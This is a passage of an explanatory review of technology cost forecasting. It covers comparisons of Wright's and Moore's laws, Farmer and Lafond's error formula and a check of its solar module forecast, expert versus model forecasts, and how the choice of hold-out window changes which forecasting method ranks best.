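| Law | What the forecast depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
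| Goddard | The current year's production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (SKC) | The current year's production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

For every feasible origin, they fitted each law to all the earlier data and forecast every later year in the record. They measured the errors in base-10 logs. This produced 37,745 errors, excluding those from the Nordhaus formula. Far fewer of these are independent, because errors from neighbouring origins resemble each other, as do the errors that different laws make on the same technology.

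To compare the laws despite this, they used a *mixed-effects model*, which separates the effect of the law from the effect of the technology. For law $f$, technology $d$ and horizon $h$, the expected square root of the absolute log error is

$$(\alpha_f + \alpha_d) + (\beta_f + \beta_d)\,h$$

The law's intercept $\alpha_f$ and slope $\beta_f$ are the same for every technology. The adjustments $\alpha_d$ and $\beta_d$ are random draws from a distribution that all technologies share. The model also allows for correlation between errors with similar origins and target dates. It has 16 parameters, whereas fitting a separate line for each law and technology would require 620.

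Intercepts for the five laws ranged from 0.16 to 0.19, and slopes from 0.024 to 0.028. With values near the middle of these ranges, a typical forecast is wrong by 10% after one year, 23% after five, a factor of 1.5 after ten and a factor of 2.9 after twenty.

None of the six laws is a no-change forecast, but they can be roughly compared with one. In Farmer and Lafond's similar collection, the median technology got cheaper by about 7% a year, so a no-change forecast would be wrong by a factor of two after ten years. The six laws did better than that, but not by a wide margin.

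Wright's law forecast costs best, with Moore's law close behind. The difference between their slopes was borderline significant at the 5% level. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons, and SKC's errors grew significantly faster than those of Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues attribute SKC's faster error growth to its extra parameter, which makes it prone to overfitting.

Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Changing only the slope from the best law's to the worst law's raises the typical ten-year error from a factor of 1.49 to 1.61. Changing it from the most predictable technology's to the least predictable one's raises the error from 1.15 to 2.14. The technology is therefore a much better guide to a forecast's likely accuracy than the law used. Beer, sodium and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast, but their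 costs also changed slowly, so a forecast of "no change" would have been hard to beat.

### Why the Nordhaus formula failed

Nagy and colleagues dropped the Nordhaus formula from the final comparison because it fitted past data well but its forecast errors were large and inconsistent. The formula has separate terms for progress that comes with time and progress that comes with production, and the two effects cannot be told apart from the data when production grows steadily.

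Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, cumulative production grows by 10% a year and cost falls by 5% a year. Three versions of the formula fit equally well:

| Effect of time | Effect of production | Fitted cost trend | Forecast if production growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% a year | None | −5% a year | −5% a year |
| None | −0.5% per 1% of growth | −5% a year | −2.5% a year |
| +10% a year | −1.5% per 1% of growth | −5% a year | +2.5% a year |

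In real data, the version that the regression produces depends on small fluctuations in production. If it is a bad one, the error becomes visible only when production growth changes. The formula may then predict rising costs for a technology that has always become cheaper.

### Why Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tie

Devendra Sahal's 1979 observation, described earlier, explains the near tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate $g$ and cost falls exponentially at rate $\mu$, Wright's law holds with an exponent of $\mu/g$. Nagy and colleagues estimated the two rates and the exponent separately for each technology and found that they matched this relationship closely.

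Lafond and colleagues explain why cumulative production is so smooth. It is a running total, so one unusual year changes it little. If the growth of yearly production averages $g$ and fluctuates with variance $\sigma_q^2$, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates with a variance of about

$$\sigma_q^2\tanh(g/2)$$

When production grows by 10% a year, give or take 10 percentage points, the growth rate of cumulative production varies by only about 2.2 points. Cumulative production is then so smooth that a forecaster learns little more from it than from the date.

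They tested both laws on 51 of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's collection, leaving out DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, even though its forecasts used the production that actually followed, an advantage Nagy and colleagues also gave it. A forecaster who had to predict production too could easily lose this small gain in accuracy.

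An earlier study, Alberth (2008), found that Wright's law forecast costs far better than a time trend did. Alberth scored the forecasts after a set number of doublings of production, whereas Lafond and colleagues scored them after a set number of years.

The production data are also incomplete, because most records start after the technology was already on sale. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by assuming that output had always grown at its average rate over the record, a method they call "largely untested". For the solvent isopropyl alcohol, whose output grew by about 2.2% a year, this adds 45 years' worth of production before the first observation. Cumulative production then takes about 30 years to double, so the fitted curve implies a 69% fall in cost for each doubling.

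The near tie between the two laws leaves open whether a government subsidy for production would make a technology cheaper sooner. It would if extra production causes costs to fall, but not if costs fall with time for other reasons. Causation may also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Magee and others in which costs kept falling exponentially in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. Nagy and colleagues say that separating the two laws would require enough cases in which production did not grow exponentially, and their database had none.

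Forecasts for an accelerated programme are also less certain. If past production growth was constant at $r_p$ and future growth averages $r_f$, Lafond and colleagues' formula gives Wright's law an average squared error of

$$\sigma^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\left(\frac{r_f}{r_p}\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the yearly shocks and $m$ is the number of past changes. With five past changes and a ten-year horizon, doubling the rate of production growth triples the average squared error, from $30\sigma^2$ to $90\sigma^2$. Any error in the estimated effect of production now applies to twice as much growth.

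### An error formula for any technology

Farmer and Lafond asked how large the errors of a single technique, the random walk with drift, should be. If a formula correctly predicts the size of past errors across many technologies, a forecaster can use it to put error bars on a new forecast.

The derivation starts from the two sources of error described earlier, future shocks and the error in the estimated drift. If the true yearly drift is $\mu$ and its estimate is $\hat\mu$, the log error after $h$ years is

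$$\mathcal{E} = h(\mu-\hat\mu) + \sum_{i=1}^{h} n_i$$

Each shock $n_i$ has variance $K^2$, so $h$ independent shocks have a total variance of $hK^2$. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is the average of $m$ past changes, which gives it a variance of $K^2/m$. Multiplying the drift error by $h$ multiplies its variance by $h^2$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up to the formula used in earlier sections:

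$$K^2\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

Some technologies are much more volatile than others. Yearly shocks are about 24% for transistors and 2% for milk, so a typical squared error for transistors is 144 times as large as one for milk. To keep a few volatile technologies from dominating the pooled result, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by $\hat K$, the volatility estimated from the same $m$ changes as the drift.

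This step adds an error of its own. When $\hat K$ happens to be too small, the ratio becomes too large. With normally distributed shocks, the ratio $\mathcal{E}/(\hat K\sqrt{h+h^2/m})$ follows a Student t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom, whose variance is $(m-1)/(m-3)$. The expected normalised squared error is therefore

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(h+\frac{h^2}{m}\right)$$

The formula depends only on the horizon and the number of past changes. It holds only for more than three past changes, because the expected value is infinite with three or fewer.

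| Horizon | Normalised, $m=5$ | Normalised, $m=16$ | In units of true $K^2$, $m=5$ | In units of true $K^2$, $m=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 20 | 7.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 10 years | 60 | 18.75 | 30 | 16.25 |
| 20 years | 200 | 52 | 100 | 45 |

At a ten-year horizon, using 16 past changes instead of 5 cuts the normalised squared error by 69%. Part of that improvement comes from a better estimate of volatility, which makes the error bars more reliable but does not change the central forecast. The squared error of the forecast itself falls by 46%, and its RMSE by 26%.

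Five-change windows allowed 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had horizons of 20 years or less. In Farmer and Lafond's main comparison of window lengths, the longest window, sixteen changes, did best, as the formula predicts for a constant rate of progress. Fewer than a third of the technologies had records long enough for longer windows. Farmer and Lafond also tested windows of up to 35 changes, with similar results, but only five technologies had enough data for a window of 35.

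They also found that faster progress is noisier. A straight-line fit gives yearly shocks of about 10% for a technology that improves by 10% a year, and 40% for one that improves by 50%. They know of no prior reason to expect this, but suggest it may reflect a trade-off between risk and return in research investment.

### Testing the formula on simulated copies of the data

The basic formula gets the growth of errors with horizon about right, but it predicts squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to *autocorrelation*, the tendency of an unusually large fall in cost to follow another. They changed the model to

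$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

where $v_t$ is a fresh shock and $\theta$ is the fraction of last year's shock that carries over. Shocks that come in runs cancel less often, so errors accumulate faster. The term $h + h^2/m$, or $A$ for short, becomes

$$\frac{-2\theta + \left(1+\frac{2(m-1)\theta}{m}+\theta^2\right)A}{1+\theta^2}$$

With five past changes and a ten-year horizon, setting $\theta$ to 0.63 raises this term from 30 to 51.

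To check whether a given $\theta$ is consistent with the data, they could not treat thousands of overlapping forecasts as independent. They used a *surrogate data test*, which works like this:

1. For each technology, simulate a cost record of the same length as the real one, using its estimated drift and volatility and the chosen $\theta$.
2. Run exactly the same hindcasts on the simulated records.
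3. Calculate the same summary of the errors.
4. Repeat thousands of times, then see whether the real result would be unusual among the simulated ones.

The simulated forecasts overlap in the same way as the real ones, so the test allows for the overlap automatically. It also does not rely on the formula with autocorrelation, which is only approximate for small $m$.

With $\theta=0$, the real errors were far outside the simulated range. Farmer and Lafond then compared the whole distribution of errors with 10,000 simulated datasets. Depending on how they measured the distance between distributions, the p-values were between 0.1% and 1.1% for $\theta=0.25$ and between 16% and 21% for $\theta=0.63$. The result for $\theta=0.63$ is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had chosen that value to match the size of these same errors.

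The meaning of 0.63 is also unclear. Estimates of $\theta$ from the individual records average 0.27, excluding eight that look unreliable. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that averaging a random walk over each period creates autocorrelation by itself, equivalent for yearly averages to a $\theta$ of about 0.27. Averaging costs by year could therefore explain the individual estimates but not the larger forecast errors. The higher value may compensate for something else the model omits, such as gradual changes in the rate of progress.

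For Wright's law, Lafond and colleagues instead used 0.19, the average of the individual estimates, and found that the real errors were compatible with their simulations. The value that best matched the errors was about 0.4, but it changed with the window length and the maximum horizon. They take this as a sign that the model is wrong in some way or that the process changes over time. At long horizons, a value of 0.63 makes error bars about 18% wider than 0.19 does. The wider bars are the safer choice until someone tests both values on other technologies.

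### What the pool leaves out

The surrogate test simulates each technology separately, so it leaves out shocks that hit many technologies in the same year. Farmer and Lafond class 39 of the 53 technologies as chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a single book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A change in the price of oil, for example, could affect many of these records at once. The 53 technologies therefore provide fewer than 53 independent trials, and the true range of chance results is probably wider than the simulated one.

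Farmer and Lafond used the full records to exclude 13 technologies, including crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar, gas-fired power plants and nuclear electricity. Among the remaining technologies, progress at long horizons still tended to be slower than forecast, though the bias was not significant at horizons of up to 11 years. Restoring technologies whose costs fell early and then stalled would increase this bias.

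The error formula is therefore best supported for products that keep improving, especially industrial chemicals, over horizons of about a decade.

### A solar forecast that has come due

Farmer and Lafond used this formula to forecast solar module costs, and their forecast, made in advance, did well against a 2023 cost figure. The inputs were the 2013 cost of $0.82 a watt, 33 past changes, a drift of −0.10 a year, yearly shocks of 0.15 and a $\theta$ of 0.63. The other technologies affected only $\theta$, which changes only the width of the error bars.

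For 2024, eleven years ahead, the median forecast is

$$0.82\,e^{-0.10\times 11} \approx 0.27 \text{ dollars a watt, in 2013 dollars.}$$

The standard deviation on the log scale is 0.77, which gives a 95% interval from about $0.06 to $1.24.

The latest price in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) is also for 2024. A blog post about this series, *PV panel prices just keep on sliding* (2026), puts the 2024 price at 0.2% of the 1975 price. A copy of the series at Gapminder, an educational foundation, gives the 1975 price as $115.28 a watt in 2021 dollars. The 2024 price was therefore about $0.23 a watt in 2021 dollars, or about $0.20 in 2013 dollars, since US prices in general rose by about 17% between 2013 and 2021. Because the 0.2% is rounded, the price in 2013 dollars could be anywhere from $0.15 to $0.25.

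The median forecast was a little more than a third too high. A no-change forecast would have been too high by a factor of four. The actual price was about 0.4 standard deviations below the median, and under the model there was roughly a one-in-three chance of a price that low or lower.

This is a good result for the central forecast, but it hardly tests the error bars. The 95% interval was so wide that the price could have stayed at its 2013 level and still been inside it. Setting $\theta$ to zero would have reduced the standard deviation to 0.57, and the outcome would have been just as unremarkable. The prices for 2014 to 2023 don't count as ten independent tests, because they belong to the same path.

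The price series also changes source. Our World in Data uses European benchmark prices from 2010 onwards, while Farmer and Lafond's 2013 figure came from market research firms. Any difference in level between the two sources would look like forecast error.

The next forecast to check is for 2030, with a median module price of $0.15 in 2013 dollars. Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, report that the costs of solar power have begun to stabilise and will probably fall more slowly up to 2035. Modules are only part of those costs. Module prices were about $0.20 in 2024 and would need to fall by only 4% or 5% a year to reach the 2030 median, so the forecast could still be accurate if prices fall at half their historical rate.

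### Experts against models

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) covers more technologies than the solar check, but still only six. Its expert forecasts came from *expert elicitations*, in which researchers ask specialists for a best guess and a range of likely costs. Meng and colleagues generated forecasts from various past years and compared them all with observed 2019 costs.

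The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. For 2030, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models. Since the experts' earlier ranges missed so often, a planner should probably widen their 2030 ranges before using them.

Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. This one change could have caused most of the underestimates, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than they seem. In CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, one of the researchers also cautions that the study covers a particular period and correlated energy technologies.

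Meng and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction from the one Farmer and Lafond found at long horizons. Farmer and Lafond's pool consisted mostly of chemicals, many with records that ended by the early 1970s, while Meng and colleagues studied energy technologies during a period of strong policy support. Correcting for past bias would mean raising cost forecasts based on one study and lowering them based on the other. Neither correction is safe without a reason to think that the new technology resembles those in the study used.

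Experts were also too cautious about batteries. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks. Together, they put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050, but prices reached that level in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many published projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic. Costs fell most impressively for these two technologies, so they can't show how well experts forecast technologies that disappoint. Expert forecasts for nuclear power were too optimistic.

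### Combining expert judgement with pooled data

Experts may be more useful if they instead rate how complex a technology's components are and how much each project needs to customise them. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, which uses these ratings for technologies with too little history to fit a curve. The method matches the ratings to the cost reductions per doubling of production seen in other technologies of the same type.

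Sievert and colleagues checked the method against the actual costs of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. The projected ranges overlapped the actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but three technologies are a small sample, and a range can overlap actual costs simply because it is wide. The experts also knew how solar and wind costs had changed, which could have influenced their ratings.

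A forecaster who uses a pooled learning rate must still decide which designs and countries to group together when counting experience, because experience with one design or in one country may or may not reduce costs in another. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this choice for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Different defensible groupings gave materially different cost projections even with the same learning rate, so an error bar based only on uncertainty about the rate would be too narrow.

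Production growth can matter even more. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to space launches and projects that the average cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 in 2040. The central scenario assumes that the total payload launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010. A more cautious scenario uses the 30-year average, and a more optimistic one uses the 10-year average. The paper uses Wright's law on the grounds that the literature suggests it forecasts best, but in the pooled hindcasts it led only narrowly, and those forecasts were given future production.

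The battery forecast in *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* depends just as heavily on production. It combines a 28% fall in cost per doubling with production growth that has averaged 60% a year to forecast a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Falling from $100 to $27 takes four doublings. If production grew by 60% a year until 2050, cumulative production would double nearly 18 times and the price would fall below one dollar. The forecast must therefore assume that growth slows sharply or that something else limits the fall in cost. The learning curve's $R^2$ of 0.99 does not show when that will happen.

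## How the choice of hold-out window changes the verdict

Progress in a technology may slow before, during or after the withheld years. The same forecasting technique can look excellent in one case and poor in another, so a verdict from a single window may depend more on the window's dates than on the technique.

### Four choices that are easy to confuse

When testers choose a hold-out window, they are really making four choices:

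- where the window starts
- how long it lasts
- which horizons it mixes
- how much earlier data remain for fitting.

In a test with one forecast origin, the number of values withheld determines when the window starts, how long it lasts, which forecast horizons it includes and how much data is left for fitting. If a tester with 30 yearly values withholds the last ten, the window starts in year 21, mixes horizons of one to ten years and leaves 20 values for fitting. Withholding only the last five changes all four properties. If the ranking of the techniques also changes, the tester can't tell which of these changes was responsible.

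With rolling origins, a tester can change one thing at a time. For example, the tester could score only five-year forecasts of years 21 to 30, first fitting each one to the last 15 values up to its origin, then to the last ten. The dates and the horizon stay the same, so any change in the ranking must come from the amount of fitting data.

Some of these choices may not matter. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared about two dozen methods for forecasting the monthly value of work on a marketplace for technicians. Doubling the horizon from six to twelve months left the ranking almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Twelve months is short for a technology forecast, however, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of horizon doesn't matter. Forecasting individual customers instead of the market total did change the ranking,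 moving the company's own method from second of 19 to 23rd of 25.

### A technology that slows down

A constructed series shows how much the start of the window can matter. Performance doubles every year from year 0 to year 8, then grows by 0.4 doublings a year, or about 32%. There is no noise. Three techniques each forecast the next three years:

- the *long-run trend* continues the average yearly growth since year 0
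- the *recent trend* continues the average of the last three yearly changes
- *no change* repeats the last value.

The table gives the mean absolute error in doublings, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

| Origin | Years forecast | Long-run trend | Recent trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 6 to 8 | **0** | **0** | 2 |
| Year 8 | 9 to 11 | 1.2 | 1.2 | **0.8** |
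| Year 11 | 12 to 14 | 0.87 | **0** | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.69 | **0.40** | 1.2 |

From year 5, growth continues at one doubling a year, so both trend forecasts are exactly right. The no-change forecast misses by 1, 2 and 3 doublings in successive years.

From year 8, both trends still predict one doubling a year, but performance grows by only 0.4 doublings a year. After one, two and three years, the trend forecasts are too high by 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 doublings. The no-change forecast is too low by 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, so it is the most accurate of the three.

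By year 11, the last three changes are all 0.4 doublings, and the recent trend is exactly right again. The long-run trend still includes the fast years and averages 0.84 doublings a year (9.2 doublings in 11 years), so its forecasts are too high by 0.44, 0.87 and 1.31 doublings. The long-run trend now does slightly worse than a forecast of no change.

No technique forecasts best in all three windows. Depending on the window, a tester who used only one could truthfully report that trends forecast perfectly, that a forecast of no change beats any trend, or that only recent data are worth using.

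The length of the window can also affect the result. Both trend forecasts made from year 7 are right for one year and then increasingly too high. They are closer than a no-change forecast up to five years ahead, level with it at six years and further off after that. But their average error stays lower in any window shorter than eleven years, so a ten-year window would favour the trends even though the no-change forecast was closer in each of the last four years. A planner who used that average to choose a method for forecasting ten years ahead would choose the less accurate one.

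### What the average hides

The recent trend has the lowest average error, 0.40 doublings, but its errors in the three windows were 0, 1.2 and 0. A planner who expected a typical miss of 0.40 doublings, a factor of 1.3, would get either a perfect forecast or one that was typically wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The average also depends on how many of the windows start just before a slowdown. If three windows in four had been like the one from year 8 and the fourth like the one from year 11, the recent-trend forecast would have averaged 0.9 and the no-change forecast 0.8, so the no-change forecast would have won instead.

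Averaging causes the same problem in the Diebold-Mariano test. *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) points out that if one technique is better in the first half of the hold-out period and worse by the same amount in the second half, the average loss difference is zero and the test has no power to detect either difference.

One alternative, a test that Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi published in 2010, averages the loss differences over a shorter window, moves that window through the hold-out period and checks whether the largest average is too large to be chance. Demetrescu and colleagues developed a version with even shorter windows, which can detect brief episodes when one forecast does better. They applied it to the Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the professionals typically outperformed autoregressions and no-change forecasts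 mainly in recessions, and did about as well as them in calmer times. An average over the whole period makes the professionals look moderately better all the time.

A technology record with 20 yearly values is too short for these tests, but the tester can plot the loss differences by date to see whether one technique's advantage comes from a few years.

### A longer test or a better-fitted technique

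A longer hold-out period contains more forecasts to score but leaves less data for fitting the technique. The error formula for a random walk with drift, $K^2(h+h^2/m)$, shows the size of this trade-off for five-year forecasts from a record of 30 yearly values.

If the tester withholds only the last five years, the drift estimate uses 24 past changes and the expected squared error is $6.0K^2$, close to the $5.9K^2$ that a forecaster with the full record should expect. But the test contains only one five-year forecast, and a single squared error is a very noisy estimate of the expected squared error. If errors are normally distributed, the standard deviation of the squared error is 1.4 times its mean.

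If the tester instead makes forecasts from years 10, 15, 20 and 25, the expected squared error averages $6.7K^2$. This overstates the real forecaster's squared error by about 15%, but averaging four forecasts roughly halves the noise. For a technique this simple, the longer test is clearly better.

A short fitting period may reduce accuracy much more for a technique with more parameters. Ten early values may give almost no information about an S-curve's ceiling, so a test from year 10 could understate how well the S-curve would work for a forecaster who will have 30 values and a visible inflection point. A no-change forecast needs no fitting, so it loses no accuracy from a short fitting period.

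The choice of hold-out window can reverse the ranking of two forecasting methods even when the technology keeps improving at the same average rate. Suppose performance improves by an average of 2.5% a year, with yearly shocks of 10%. In year 10, with nine yearly changes available to estimate the trend, a random walk with drift should beat a no-change forecast only if average improvement exceeds 3.3% a year, so the no-change forecast should win. By year 25, with 24 changes available, the threshold falls to 2.0%, and the random walk with drift should win.

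Fitting only recent data involves a similar trade-off. In the constructed series, the recent trend did well after the slowdown because there was no noise. Suppose growth had slowed only from 1.0 to 0.9 doublings a year. For a three-year forecast from year 11, the recent trend would have a lower expected squared error than the long-run trend only if yearly shocks were smaller than about 11%. With larger shocks, the error added by estimating growth from only three changes would outweigh the benefit of excluding the fast years.

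Hansen and Timmermann show that statistical tests comparing a benchmark with a larger model containing it have more power to detect a real improvement when the hold-out period is longer. Diebold uses this result to argue against splitting the record, since the power comes entirely from the data after the split. The result concerns detecting a relationship, not the size of a ten-year forecast's errors.

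Choosing a model by its score on one part of the record is also inefficient, but Diebold (2017) describes research showing that *bagging* can greatly reduce the loss of efficiency. Bagging repeats the whole selection on many resampled versions of the data and averages the forecasts, so no single split determines the result.

### How searching for a split creates false positives

A tester who tries several windows and reports the best one is more likely to get a good result by chance. Hansen and Timmermann studied this effect by comparing a benchmark regression with a larger one whose extra predictors are useless. They considered every split that leaves between 10% and 90% of the data for the initial fitting, and calculated how often the larger model would look significantly better on at least one split.

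| Intended false positive rate | Actual rate, one useless predictor | Actual rate, five useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | nearly 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

The false positives come mostly from short windows at the end of the record. Searching only the splits between 80% and 90% of the way through the record raises a 5% false-positive rate above 10%. A few lucky years can dominate a short window, whereas a real advantage tends to be clearer in a longer one. Hansen and Timmermann note that researchers often use short hold-out periods, where false positives are most likely and power is lowest.

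Their correction applies a stricter threshold to the smallest p-value from all the splits. To be significant at the 5% level, that p-value must fall below 1.3% with one extra predictor and below 1.1% with two. This is much less strict than a Bonferroni correction, which would require a p-value below 0.06% for 80 possible splits. Neighbouring splits share most of their data, so trying all of them is like making only about four independent attempts.

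The correction is also relevant to a tester who tried only one split, if other researchers' results from many splits of the same data influenced which one the tester chose. The effect is the same as if the tester had done the search.

These thresholds are for long series, linear regressions and squared errors, so they don't apply directly to an S-curve fitted to 20 values. To find a suitable threshold, a forecaster could instead simulate many records in which neither technique has an advantage, search the same windows in each, and count how often the best result is at least as good as the best result from the real data.

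### Tests that allow for every estimation window

Inoue and Rossi studied a related choice, the number of past values used to estimate each model. In a rolling test, this number usually also determines when the first forecast is made, because forecasting can't start until that many values are available.

Relying on one estimation window can lead to two opposite mistakes. A researcher who tries many windows and reports only the best may find forecasting skill where there is none, and one who picks a single window arbitrarily may fail to detect real skill.

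In simulations with 200 observations and a 5% significance level, trying every estimation window from 30 to 170 observations produced false positives in 17.5% to 25% of runs, depending on the type of test. Trying only five windows still produced them in about 13% to 15%. Longer series don't solve the problem, because the range of possible windows grows with the series.

Inoue and Rossi calculate the test statistic for every window from 15% to 85% of the sample, then use either the largest value or the average. For a two-sided Diebold-Mariano comparison, the largest value must exceed 2.75 instead of the usual 1.96. The average needs to exceed only 1.74, because averaging reduces the effect of windows that produce a large value by chance.

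In one simulation, an extra predictor was useful for the first 80 observations and then stopped working. A test with a 20-observation estimation window detected its usefulness in 93% of runs. With an 80-observation window, the test detected it in only 23%, because the forecasts began just as the predictor stopped working. The largest-value test detected it in 94% of runs and the average test in 65%.

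The new tests are not always this powerful, and their protection against a lucky window can make a temporary advantage very hard to find. Inoue and Rossi compared two models, neither a special case of the other, with a change at the same date. A test on the 20-observation window detected the difference in 33% of runs, the largest-value test in 8% and the average test in 3%.

The two tests can also disagree on real data. Inoue and Rossi examined whether differences in interest rates between countries help predict exchange rates, using monthly data from 1973 to 2008 and a no-change benchmark. With a 120-month estimation window, interest rates added useful information for two of eight countries. They did so for six countries under the largest-value test and for only one under the average test.

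These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Interest rates seem to have helped in at least one estimation window for most of the countries, but rarely in a typical one. They tended to help more with short windows, which Inoue and Rossi think may reflect changes in the relationship over time. A significant largest value does not show which window a forecaster should use next. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond found that longer estimation windows gave smaller errors.

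### Telephones and the stage of growth

In *Forecasting with growth curves* (1995), Meade and Islam tested 17 growth curve models on 25 series of telephone penetration, the spread of telephones through a population, in 15 countries. They fitted each model to 20 years of data and calculated its RMSE and MAPE over a single hold-out window, the last 10 or 11 years.

The simple logistic, the Gompertz and the local logistic, which starts its forecast from the latest observation, did significantly better than models such as the extended logistic and the flexible logistic. Most of the better models were simple curves, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that extra parameters tend to improve the fit more than the forecast.

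This comparison covers 25 series, so it is much stronger evidence than a test on one country. But each series has only one hold-out window, at the end of the record, and the scores combine horizons from one year to a decade. The comparison therefore can't show whether the same curves would have forecast best 15 years earlier, when many networks were smaller. Sood and colleagues' test of Step And Wait has the same limitation because it uses a single five-year window.

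A study of mobile phones suggests that the best model depends on the stage of growth. Wu and Chu (2010), in *Diffusion models of mobile telephony*, compared four models on subscriber numbers in Taiwan from 1988 to 2007. The Gompertz curve performed best before subscriptions took off, while the logistic did best after the inflection point and over the whole period.

Growth begins to slow at the inflection point, which a Gompertz curve reaches at about 37% of its ceiling and a logistic curve at 50%. Wu and Chu attribute the logistic's success to network effects, meaning that a phone becomes more useful as more people have one.

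The logistic performed better overall, but the Gompertz was better in the early 1990s, so the overall result would have misled a forecaster working then. But that forecaster could not have been sure which stage the market was in, because the inflection point is obvious only afterwards. A rule such as "use the Gompertz before take-off and the logistic after the inflection point" therefore needs a way to identify the stage from past data alone.

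Taiwan's mobile phones are only one case, but Glavackij and colleagues found a similar reversal in a test on research papers. The S-curve's mean error on the withheld fields was worse than ARIMA's at the emerging stage but better at the established stage. Neither study shows how often such reversals happen with cost or performance.

Checking a model's stability before choosing it can reduce the risk. Meade's *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications* describes a procedure from his 1998 paper with Islam that selects models by how well they fit and how stable their one-step-ahead forecasts are, then combines the selected models' forecasts. The forecaster doesn't have to rely on one curve, although good one-step-ahead forecasts are still weak evidence of how a model will perform over ten years.

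### Windows that contain a shock

The effect of a temporary shock depends on whether it hits the forecast origin or a later year. Suppose performance grows by 0.4 doublings a year, except that a materials shortage lowers the year 11 value by 0.5 doublings. Performance returns to trend in year 12.

If the forecast origin is year 10, the recent trend is wrong only in year 11, and its mean error over three years is 0.17 doublings. If the origin is year 11, the recent trend starts from a value that is too low and underestimates growth, so its mean error rises to 0.83 doublings. A trend line fitted to the whole record would be much less sensitive to the low value. Moving the origin by one year can therefore change which technique looks better, even though the shock lasted only one year.

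In one of their two examples of shocks in economic data, Hansen and Timmermann tested whether the *default spread*, the difference in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, helped to predict US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. All the hold-out windows ended in 2010. Windows that started after the mid-1970s gave little evidence that the spread helped. Windows that started between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, and so included the first oil shock, consistently gave p-values below 5% or 10%.

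A researcher could have reported a discovery by starting the hold-out window in 1965, or a failure by starting it in 1980. The smallest p-value from any window was 3.4%, but correcting for the search across windows raised it above 10%. The evidence for another predictor, the *dividend yield* (dividends divided by share prices), remained significant after the correction.

Hansen and Timmermann's other example was inflation. They added four summary measures of the economy, based on 131 data series, to a simple autoregression. The larger model showed no advantage in windows that started in the mid-1970s, but p-values fell below 10% for some that started in the early 1980s, after the Federal Reserve had changed its policy in 1979. The best result was not significant after correction. They repeated the test using only data from 1983 onward and again found no significant improvement.

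Repeating the test without the disrupted years is a good approach because readers can see both results. If those years are silently removed, almost any bad forecast could be excused, since there is nearly always some event that could explain it. If the technique will have to forecast through shortages and price spikes, its errors in those years count in judging its accuracy.

### Recent windows or all of them

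The reason to test on recent windows is that a technology, its makers and the way it is measured may have changed. In the constructed series, a test from year 5 gives no direct evidence of how to forecast a technology that now grows at 0.4 doublings a year. The same problem arises with AI doubling times when recent progress differs from the long-run trend.

Rankings from a single recent window are an unreliable guide to later rankings. *A Verifier from the Past* (2026) ranks different ways of presenting past data to the forecasting model Chronos-2 and measures how well rankings from past tests predict later ones. The median correlation between past and later rankings was 0.63 when the study averaged results over many windows, but only 0.25 for individual windows. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) ranks twelve forecasting models on live data, and its rankings kept changing over four consecutive weeks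 even though the rules stayed the same.

Both results come from data with far more observations than a technology record, so the exact numbers don't apply to technology forecasts. The difficulty is probably worse with yearly data, because the latest five-year window contains only one five-year forecast.

Older windows also show how a technique behaves when conditions change. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* gives this as one reason to use rolling origins, since they expose a model to patterns and anomalies that a single window may miss. Errors from the year 8 slowdown are still useful because another slowdown could occur.

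A forecaster can use both kinds of evidence by asking how each technique would do if recent conditions continued and if they changed. Suppose the forecaster in year 14 thinks growth will either continue at 0.4 doublings a year or stop completely. If it continues, the recent-trend forecast will have an error of 0 over the next three years and the no-change forecast will have an error of 0.8. If it stops, the errors will be reversed. The recent-trend forecast therefore has the lower expected error if the chance of a stop is below 50%.

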